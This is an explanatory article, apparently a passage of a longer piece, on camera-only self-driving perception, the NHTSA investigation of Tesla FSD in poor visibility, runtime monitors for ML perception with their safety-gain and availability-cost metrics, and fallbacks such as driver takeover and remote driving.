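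False braking can be common without causing crashes. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing summary of a four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars, lists about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. The agency closed the case in June 2026, and reports had fallen from 45 in 2024 to three since the start of 2026, according to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026). The cars were from model years 2021 and 2022, when Tesla was switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, so the count can't show which design brakes falsely more often.

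### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, perceives the road using only cameras, and the driver it assists must watch the road at all times. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the removal of radar by saying that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. Both statements appear in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

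The argument about noise is stronger than it may sound. Extra information can't hurt an ideal system, but a real network may combine coarse radar data with camera data badly and do worse than with the camera alone. Every car needs a good camera model anyway, because only cameras can read signs, lane markings and traffic lights. Engineers who don't have to resolve conflicts between sensors can use that time to improve it.

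Cost is another reason not to add a sensor. If a radar cost $100 per car, fitting it to 3.2 million cars would cost $320 million, before wiring, calibration and repairs. A cheaper system can also reach more drivers. For cars already sold, new hardware compares even less favourably, because it requires a workshop visit, while an update arrives over the air.

The comparison with human eyes is weakest at night. In 2018, 76% of the 6,283 pedestrians killed in US crashes died in the dark, according to Mobility Engineering Technology, and nearly all the drivers were relying on their eyes. Alcohol and speed contributed to many of those deaths, but matching human vision would still leave a large risk.

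Tesla can also improve what it gets from the camera. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare. In November 2026 it began releasing FSD version 15. Tesla says in the release notes that an upgraded vision model improves the "critical intervention rate by 25x" and that the new version handles speed better in bad weather (Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026)).

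Like a human driver, a camera-only car can slow down when its view becomes poor, or it can warn its driver, but only if it detects the problem.

### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's FSD recognises when its cameras can no longer see well enough. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system meant to do this and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it was examining nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian.

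NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, a day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

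On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, a stage that often precedes a recall. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. It is hard to estimate how often the system fails from nine crashes in so large a fleet, and Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

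In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. NHTSA also asks how changes intended to reduce false braking in poor visibility affected missed detections, and why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

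The investigation of Tesla has limited relevance to pedestrians at night in rain. A footnote in the letter separates glare, fog and dust from ordinary rain and darkness, which a car may be able to handle with its wipers and headlights. The alleged defect is also a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the absence of radar, so a finding against Tesla would not show how much a second sensor would help.

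NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about the radar document. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis that had not led to a recall. Outsiders may not learn much from Tesla's answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page around the time of the upgrade were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

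### Safety before cost

The dispute over radar mixes safety with cost. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (November 2026), Ferreira and Fallahi propose a way to separate them. They first reject every design that lacks a required capability, either in normal operation or after a fault. They then compare the costs of only the remaining designs, so a low price can't make up for inadequate safety.

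Suppose engineers allow a joint miss rate of 1% at night in rain. In tests, the rate is 10% for the camera alone, 2% with radar added, 0.8% with a thermal camera added, and 0.3% with both a thermal camera and lidar added. The first two designs exceed the limit, so the engineers reject them whatever they cost and choose the cheaper of the other two. If they had used a scoring system that traded safety against price, they could have picked the radar design because it was cheap.

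Ferreira and Fallahi add a check on direction. A car may have enough sensing overall but too little on one side, as when a forward radar doesn't cover a pedestrian approaching from the right at a junction. The requirement also depends on what the car must do after a fault. A car that only has to stop safely after losing its camera needs less backup than one that has to finish the trip.

The study demonstrates a method using invented inputs, so its results are not evidence about real sensors. Its best design cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55% and remained cheaper than the reference design in all 5,000 cost scenarios sampled. Moving or combining functions produced more acceptable designs than removing parts. The formula for overlapping sensors has the same form as the calculation for independent failures, but Ferreira and Fallahi warn that it is not a probability model and that engineers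 must account for common causes of failure separately. With measured inputs, the method could also compare extra sensors with domain restrictions. For example, if the car never drives at night in rain, the requirement for that condition no longer applies, and the camera-only design may become acceptable again.

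## Adding a runtime monitor

Software that combines several sensors works best if it can estimate how far to trust each one at each moment. A runtime monitor can supply that estimate, for a combined system or for a camera alone. When the monitor rejects an input or an output, the car can rely on another sensor, slow down or switch to its fallback.

The main advantage of a monitor is that it restricts the model only when necessary. A ban on driving in night rain cancels every trip in those conditions, whereas a perfect monitor would reject only the images in which the model misses someone, so the service would keep all the driving that the car could do safely. A monitor may also catch conditions that engineers didn't think to exclude. For example, a check for unusual images might flag smoke from a roadside fire.

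A runtime monitor is more necessary for missed objects than for most other errors. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar detectors, describes a miss as a silent failure because the software that plans the car's path receives no sign that anything is absent. Engineers can also add many kinds of monitor to a finished model without retraining it, and the images a monitor rejects are useful later. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a design in which an alarm about an abnormal scene starts a recording of the sensor data for future retraining.

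### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three kinds by what each examines. They built one of each for a model that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

A condition monitor checks whether the system is inside its ODD by comparing live readings with limits that engineers set for measurable attributes. The runway version checks six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude, such as its distance from the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and its roll angle (at most 10 degrees either way). For a car, the readings could come from a clock, a light sensor and a rain sensor. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a proof of concept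 for automated valet parking that grades conditions instead of only allowing or forbidding them. For example, rain counts as heavy from 7.7 mm per hour. The readings feed a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, which calculates how much confidence to place in the object detector under the current conditions.

A familiarity monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The runway version does this without using the perception model. It measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. It fits a curve to the distribution of each property across the training images and marks the extreme ends, for example the outermost 1%. In flight it rejects a new image if any of the four properties falls in a marked range.

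An error monitor checks for signs that the model is going wrong after the model has processed all or part of the image. The runway version collects the values in the network's last layer for every correct training detection, groups similar sets of values and records the range that each group covers. It rejects a new detection as suspect if the values fall outside all the recorded ranges. Other error monitors use the model's confidence score, compare the answers of several models, or check consistency over time. For example, a pedestrian who appears in one image, disappears in the next and returns in the third was probably there in all three.

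| Monitor | What it examines | Can it recognise night rain? | How errors escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Measurements such as rain, light and position | Yes, if the car measures both rain and light | The model also fails in permitted conditions |
| Familiarity | The image, before the model uses it | Only if rainy nights were rare in the training data | The model fails on familiar images |
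| Error | The model's internal values or outputs | No, but it may catch misses that happen there | The failure looks normal from inside the model |

Only the condition monitor can reliably recognise a known slice, and only for conditions the car can measure. The same check enforces an ODD restriction during a trip, so it preserves more service than a ban based on forecasts. However, it still rejects every image in the slice, including those the model would have handled well.

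A familiarity monitor can fail to flag a weak slice. Suppose 5% of the training images show rainy nights and the monitor rejects anything darker than the darkest 1% of training images. At least four in five of the rainy-night training images are bright enough to pass, and new images like them will pass too. The model may still do badly on them because the labels were wrong or the pedestrians were barely visible. Retraining can make this worse. If engineers add thousands of rainy-night images and refit the monitor to the larger training set, it will stop rejecting such images whether or not the model has learned to handle them.

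Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a model usually gets some of its own training examples wrong, so it can fail even on an input that perfectly matches the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that input checks work well when the ODD is clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors inside it. A model with a known weak slice inside the ODD does not meet the second condition.

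Error monitors have a different gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even though the model's internal representation lacks the features that normally support that answer. The paper proposes discarding such predictions. Missed pedestrians are even harder to catch, because a monitor that inspects the values behind each detected box has nothing to inspect when there is no box.

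### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so its catch rate alone says little. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that also count what the monitor leaves and what it costs. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$:

$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^{S}_{f,m}(x_i) - R^{S}_{f}(x_i)\right]$$

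$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^{S}_{f^*}(x_i) - R^{S}_{f,m}(x_i)\right]$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R^{M}_{f}(x_i) - R^{M}_{f,m}(x_i)\right]$$

$R^S$ scores how safe the outcome is after a prediction, and $R^M$ scores how much of its task the system completes. The subscript $f$ stands for the model alone, $f,m$ for the model with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a model that is always right. Safety gain ($SG$) is the safety the monitor adds, residual hazard ($RH$) is the danger that remains, and availability cost ($AC$) is the useful operation the monitor takes away.

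Dario and colleagues simplify the scores by treating every image separately and every error as equally dangerous. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ the right answer and $m(x_i) = 1$ a rejection, the three measures become shares of all test images:

$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\right]$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i,\ m(x_i)=0\right]$$

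$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)= y_i,\ m(x_i)=1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $SG$ and $RH$ add up to the model's error rate, so in this version a monitor can only move errors from $RH$ to $SG$.

We can also use the measures to test whether a monitor is useful, by comparing it with one that rejects the same share of images at random. Random rejection catches errors in proportion to the number of images rejected. If the model is wrong on 20% of images, rejecting 40% of all images at random gives a safety gain of about 8%.

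### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all taken from within the permitted approach path. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some taken from outside that path. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict standard, which counted a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

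The table gives each result as a percentage of all 2,212 images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of errors that rejecting the same number of images at random would catch on average.

| Monitors | Errors caught (SG) | Errors left (RH) | Wrongly rejected (AC) | Caught by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
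| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Condition and familiarity | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Condition and error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
| Familiarity and error | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the three monitors caught about 215 errors, just under half of the total (9.7 of 20.2 percentage points). They also wrongly rejected nearly 690 images, which is 31.1% of all images and 39% of those the model had handled correctly.

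Dario and colleagues read the results as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since combinations caught more errors than any single monitor. A comparison with random rejection gives this weaker support. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Leaving out the familiarity monitor would have made that error rate 17.6% and avoided wrongly rejecting a tenth of all images. Only the error monitor clearly beat chance by itself, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

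The condition monitor did little to reduce errors because the model was wrong on 22% of the images it rejected and on 20% of those it accepted. The permitted approach path marked where the aircraft was supposed to fly, but the model was nearly as accurate outside it. The dataset contained no weather information, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain.

A monitor for a weak slice should do much better, because errors are concentrated there by definition. The worst slice that Gannamaneni and colleagues found for Faster R-CNN contains 14% of the pedestrians and has an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. A condition monitor that recognised this slice perfectly would catch errors on $0.14 \times 0.22 = 3.1$% of pedestrians, about half of all errors, and wrongly reject $0.14 \times 0.78 = 10.9$% of pedestrians. The three runway monitors together caught a similar share of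 errors, but with about three times as many wrong rejections.

### Corrupted images

In a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the 2,212 images with brightness changes, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left out the condition monitor because altering an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position. Some of the results are below, again as percentages of all images.

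| Damage | Model errors | Familiarity: caught | Familiarity: wrongly rejected | Error monitor: caught | Error monitor: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Noise, light | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

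The familiarity monitor caught every error in the noisy images, but only because it rejected nearly all of those images. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of images, although the model was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. Sensor faults may be rare, but in a foggy city the monitor would effectively prevent driving in fog.

Medium-strength frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, nearly doubled the model's error rate, yet neither monitor caught more errors than random rejection would have. Of the five kinds of damage, this is perhaps the closest to a lens covered in raindrops, so the result is discouraging for the night-rain example.

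The experiment used deliberately simple monitors, and a better familiarity check might use the content of the image as well as its brightness and texture. All the images were synthetic, with damage added by software. Each image was also scored separately, whereas an aircraft on approach receives a continuous stream of images and could ignore a few rejections. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

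### A monitor that learns the weak conditions

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that learns from a driving model's mistakes. They ran a detector, YOLOv5x6, on 6,127 street images and recorded for each one the weather, type of road, time of day and several measures of image quality, as well as whether the detector had missed an object. An algorithm then sorted the images into groups, each represented by a typical example. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree:

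$$\mu_k(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ lists the image's conditions, $\mathbf{p}_k$ lists those of the group's typical example, and $\sigma_k$ is the group's spread. An image with the same conditions as the example has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of $\sigma_k$ has a membership of 0.5. A rule for each group then predicts whether the detector is reliable.

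The method found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One consisted of clear nights on city streets with low brightness and contrast, the other of overcast days on city streets with particular values of the same measures. A person can read and check these rules, which isn't possible with most learned monitors. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the ODD, then tested the monitor on the remaining images, about 87% of a separate set of 2,626.

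| Monitor | Missed objects: caught | Left | Wrongly rejected | Hazardous misses: caught | Left | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

Salvi and colleagues report that their fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while maintaining availability, but their figures support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor caught errors in 1.8% of images and let them through in 39.7%, while a random monitor caught over ten times as many by rejecting far more images. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, defined as failures to detect a stopped car in the zone ahead, but the test included only about ten of these, too few to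 conclude much. Errors caught and let through should also add up to the same total for every monitor if the detector and images are the same, but the totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so small differences in the table are not meaningful.

Salvi and colleagues say the gain was low because the exclusions had already removed the unreliable conditions. That is plausible for hazardous misses, which remained in about 0.5% of images. It doesn't explain the other misses, since the detector still missed something in roughly four out of ten images inside the restricted ODD. Weather, time of day and image quality evidently explain only a small part of this detector's failures.

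### False alarms over a whole trip

The neural network in the same study caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it wrongly rejected 77% of all images, so only about one alarm in 160 was justified. Because hazardous misses are rare, a monitor that wrongly rejects even a modest share of good images raises far more false alarms than true ones.

Rates per image also don't show what a passenger would experience. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so the fuzzy monitor's 1.4% would mean about 500 wrongly rejected images an hour. That monitor reduced availability the least of any in the study.

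Guerin and colleagues tested a runtime monitor in a driving simulator, evaluating it both on individual images and over whole runs. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers added disturbances such as rain, smoke or glare to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast dropped too low or if detected boxes were inconsistent from one image to the next. It performed much better on individual images than over whole runs. On images, it had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of runs without it, but cut the car's driving time by 80%.

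The monitor wrongly rejected 6.5% of images, or about one in 15, and in the simulation the first alarm ended the run. A real car could start again, so the 80% figure overstates the loss of availability. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which exaggerates the monitor's benefit.

A monitor can reduce safety when it wrongly rejects a good option. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings. It appeared to remove 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate landing zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the zone the drone finally chose, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good zone when no better one was available.

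Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If the fuzzy monitor's false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in nine hours of driving. In practice the same wet reflection can cause a false alarm in many successive images, so the true rate would be higher. Waiting for three images also takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. TRIM instead tracks how the detector's internal values change over several frames. On the nuScenes driving dataset it distinguished failures better than a matched monitor that used one frame at a time. It also reports false-alarm rates at a range of catch rates, which is more informative than results at a single threshold chosen to look good.

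### Monitors for one known failure

General monitors are designed to catch any error, but engineers with a known weak slice need a narrower one. Ferreira and colleagues wrote in 2024 that monitors for particular regions of the input were promising but that nobody had yet explored them for machine learning. The fuzzy rules are close to such monitors because they describe specific conditions. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor that is narrow in another way, since it predicts only when an object detector will miss a person, whatever the condition. It compares the detector's interpretation of the image with that of a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. Disagreement between the two is meant to reveal failures in which the detector's own values look normal.

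A monitor for missed pedestrians on rainy nights could combine the two approaches. A rain sensor and a clock would switch it on, and a learned part would then predict which images the detector was likely to get wrong. The learned part would need many examples of pedestrians missed in night rain, with reliable records of where they stood. Engineers need the same images for retraining, so once they have enough to train the monitor, they may do better to improve the detector. A monitor that only checks conditions needs far fewer examples, so it is more practical when data are scarce.

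### Failing together with the model

Critics object that a monitor may fail on the same images as the model it watches, and this partly happened in the runway experiment. With heavy noise, the model's error rate rose to 81.6%, but the error monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points of that, or about one error in seventeen, compared with a fifth of the errors on undamaged images. It rejected 13% of the noisy images, and rejecting 13% at random would have caught more than twice as many errors. Dario and colleagues attribute the weakness to the monitor's dependence on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. The monitor's safety gain on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a weak slice, and engineers have to measure it there.

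A monitor that is separate from the model catches more errors but also wrongly rejects more inputs. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for an image classifier on test images, some with altered brightness. The first used features from the classifier itself and caught 7.4 of about 32 percentage points of error, no more than random rejection would have. The second used a separate network trained on the same images and caught 18.4 points, but it wrongly rejected 30% of all images, compared with 15% for the first. A separate network has no information about which images the classifier handles well, so it rejects some of those too. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the monitor can introduce its own biases.

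A monitor is more independent of the perception model if it uses a different method than if it only uses a different network. Connected Dependability Cage compares several learned models, discards outputs that fail the check and combines the rest. It backs them up with a separate path that detects objects from their geometry, without learned recognition. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera model's output with lidar points or with a second camera. Like redundant sensing, these monitors depend on the other sensor working in the same weather.

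Tesla's degradation detection system is not independent in this way, because it relies on the cameras to determine whether they can see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, it reacted only just before impact. A rain sensor and a clock would not share a camera's blind spots, but they can only detect that a car is in night rain, not whether the model has just missed someone.

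## Handing over to a driver, a remote operator or an automatic stop

When a monitor detects night rain or an unreliable image, a fallback has to take control or change how the car drives. It can do this without fixing the weakness. For example, a human driver who takes over in night rain doesn't use the camera model, so the handover works whether the model lacked training data or the image lacked contrast.

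Every automated car needs a fallback for breakdowns and for leaving its operational design domain (ODD), so using that fallback for a newly found perception weakness mainly means adding a trigger.

A fallback can also make an ODD restriction less limiting. In the earlier rain example, tests supported the model up to 10 mm per hour, but a car that needed eight minutes to reach a safe place had to start leaving the road at 5 mm per hour. If a driver can take over within 20 seconds, the threshold rises to 10 − 1 − 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 8.8 mm per hour. In a cloudburst that strengthens by 2 mm per hour every minute, the threshold is still about 8.3 mm per hour, whereas with the eight-minute exit no reading on the road came early enough.

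### Forms of fallback

| Form | Who drives afterwards | What it needs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | The automated system | Reliable detection at short range | The model misses the person at every distance |
| Warning to a supervising driver | The driver, who should already be watching | An attentive driver | Attention fades when the system usually works |
| Takeover request | A driver who may have been watching a film | Several seconds' notice | The hazard appears too late |
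| Remote assistance or driving | The system with advice, or a person elsewhere | A working connection | The connection drops, or many cars need help at once |
| Automatic stop | Nobody | A safe place to stop | Traffic approaches from behind |

Slowing down lets the car continue its trip. Suppose that in night rain the camera model detects pedestrians reliably only within 20 metres. With the allowances used for sensor range earlier (0.35 seconds before the brakes act and a two-metre gap after stopping), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² could drive at up to 46 km/h. If the wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 38 km/h. If the model never detects the person, a lower speed makes the impact less severe but doesn't prevent it. On a motorway, a car travelling at 38 km/h would itself be a hazard.

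Level 2 systems fall back on warning a supervising driver. Under *UN Regulation No 171*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), the driver of a car with such a system remains responsible and must monitor the road at all times. The manufacturer can therefore plan for the driver to step in with little or no notice. In the Tesla crashes that US regulators reviewed, the warning came just before impact.

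### The time budget

A Level 3 system lets the driver do something else, so it has to give notice. The notice it gives is called the time budget. In their review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, split it into two parts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious action, which researchers usually detect as a small turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake pedal. The buffer is the time left to deal with what caused the request.

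The largest analysis in the review, by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), covered 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Drivers on real roads appear faster. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and the review's average for these was 1.14 seconds. Those were test drivers who were probably watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would respond.

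The rules for automated lane keeping give drivers much longer than the average takeover time. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system must wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins an automatic stop, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Within 4 seconds it must make the request more insistent, for example by vibrating the seat. A supplement adopted in 2025 appears to keep the 10-second minimum, since GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *UN R157* (2025), mentions only lane changes, terminology about restarting the engine and simpler wording.

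At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. The table compares that with the distance at which a car has to detect a pedestrian to stop in time. It assumes braking at 6 m/s², a two-metre gap and, for the driver, the average takeover time.

| Speed | Car brakes by itself | Average driver takes over, then brakes | Distance covered in 10 seconds |
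|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 56 m | 139 m |
| 100 km/h | 76 m | 142 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 123 m | 209 m | 361 m |

Dipped headlights typically reveal a person in dark clothing from well under 100 metres. By the time an average driver has taken over at 100 km/h, the car has travelled 76 metres, enough distance to have stopped by itself. Asking a person to take over can therefore make the outcome worse if the car delays braking while it waits.

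The regulation doesn't allow that delay. The system keeps driving during the transition and has to brake for hazards itself. If preventing a collision would take braking at 5 m/s² or harder, it has to make an emergency manoeuvre.

For events known in advance, such as the exit at which the driver must take over, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while stopping at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal limit for an automatic stop, so the request has to come about 520 metres ahead. The regulation counts bad weather and roadworks as unplanned events, and the car has to make the request as soon as it detects them.

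Handover works for conditions that a car can warn of well ahead, such as sunset, a band of rain on the weather radar or an unlit section of road on its map, but not for a pedestrian it detects late. Even when the condition is predictable, the system has to be safe enough to drive in it at least until the handover is complete. A 20-second handover at the start of a 20-minute shower still removes more than 98% of the car's exposure to that shower.

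### How well drivers take over

A driver who takes control in time may still drive badly afterwards. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested this with 57 drivers, each of whom took over nine times in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task, tracking a blue box on a screen. After 30 to 60 seconds the car asked the driver to take over because a crash seven seconds ahead blocked the lane, and the driver had to change lanes.

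Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, though, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered. Drivers performed best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after they took control, and most wanted more than the seven seconds they had. The preferred time budget, in seconds, rose with the takeover time:

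$$\text{preferred budget} = 0.86 \times \text{takeover time} + 6.14$$

A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would want about 8.5 seconds. A driver who needs more than 4.5 seconds to take over would want more than the UN rule's 10 seconds. The line fits the medians of groups of drivers very closely, but individual drivers vary more.

Conditions in the simulator study were easier than driving on a real rainy night. Drivers expected a request within a minute, whereas a real system might run for an hour before it needs help. The study proposes flexible time budgets only for situations that are not urgent. Feldhütter and colleagues, whose work the study cites, found that tired drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher crash risk than alert ones.

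Other experiments suggest time budgets between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic and what the researchers counted as a good takeover. A longer budget isn't always better, because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. If a car requests a takeover at the first drops of rain, its driver may learn to ignore the requests.

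### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless car can request help from a remote operator. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice while the car does the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time over a wireless connection, usually a mobile network.

Whether a remote driver can help with missed pedestrians depends on why the car misses them, because the remote driver sees the street through the car's cameras. If a pedestrian is visible in the video but the model overlooks her, the remote driver may notice her. If the camera never captured her dark coat against the road, the remote driver can't see her either, and video compression may hide more detail. A quarter-second video delay also adds 3.5 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. Remote assistance is even less useful because the car has to detect that it needs help, and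 an undetected pedestrian doesn't trigger a request. The assistant can also be wrong, as when a Waymo assistant answered "No" to a question about a school bus with active signals.

Most studies of remote drivers took place in simulators or on closed tracks, with untrained participants. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) instead analysed driving on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. The drivers worked for Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely, and two of the three researchers were affiliated with it. Control of the car improved with experience up to about 600 km. Progress through traffic levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. Training on the specific area and its conditions worked better than other training.

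These results show that people need time to learn remote driving. At the speeds measured, 600 km takes about 26 hours. If night rain required separate practice, a remote driver who covered 10 km in it each week would need more than a year to reach 600 km. The study measured driving quality by events such as hard braking, sharp steering and sudden changes in acceleration, so it doesn't measure how often remote drivers miss pedestrians.

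Remote driving is also hard to staff when the weakness is linked to weather. One car with a blocked sensor needs one remote driver, but a shower reaches every car in a district at about the same time. If 200 cars needed remote driving at once, the fleet operator would need 200 trained people on duty or would have to stop most of the cars.

The connection can also fail. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that this makes it unsafe to use remote driving wherever the automated system can't cope. For example, if a remote driver takes over in heavy rain because it lies outside the system's ODD, a dropped connection leaves the car relying on a system that wasn't designed for those conditions. The car could collide with someone or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

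One proposal would allow remote operation only where the car can bring itself to a minimal risk condition without a connection, and suggests a dedicated on-board system for this. An operator would then not have to prove that the mobile network never fails, which is probably impossible. The rule would apply to remote assistance as well as remote driving.

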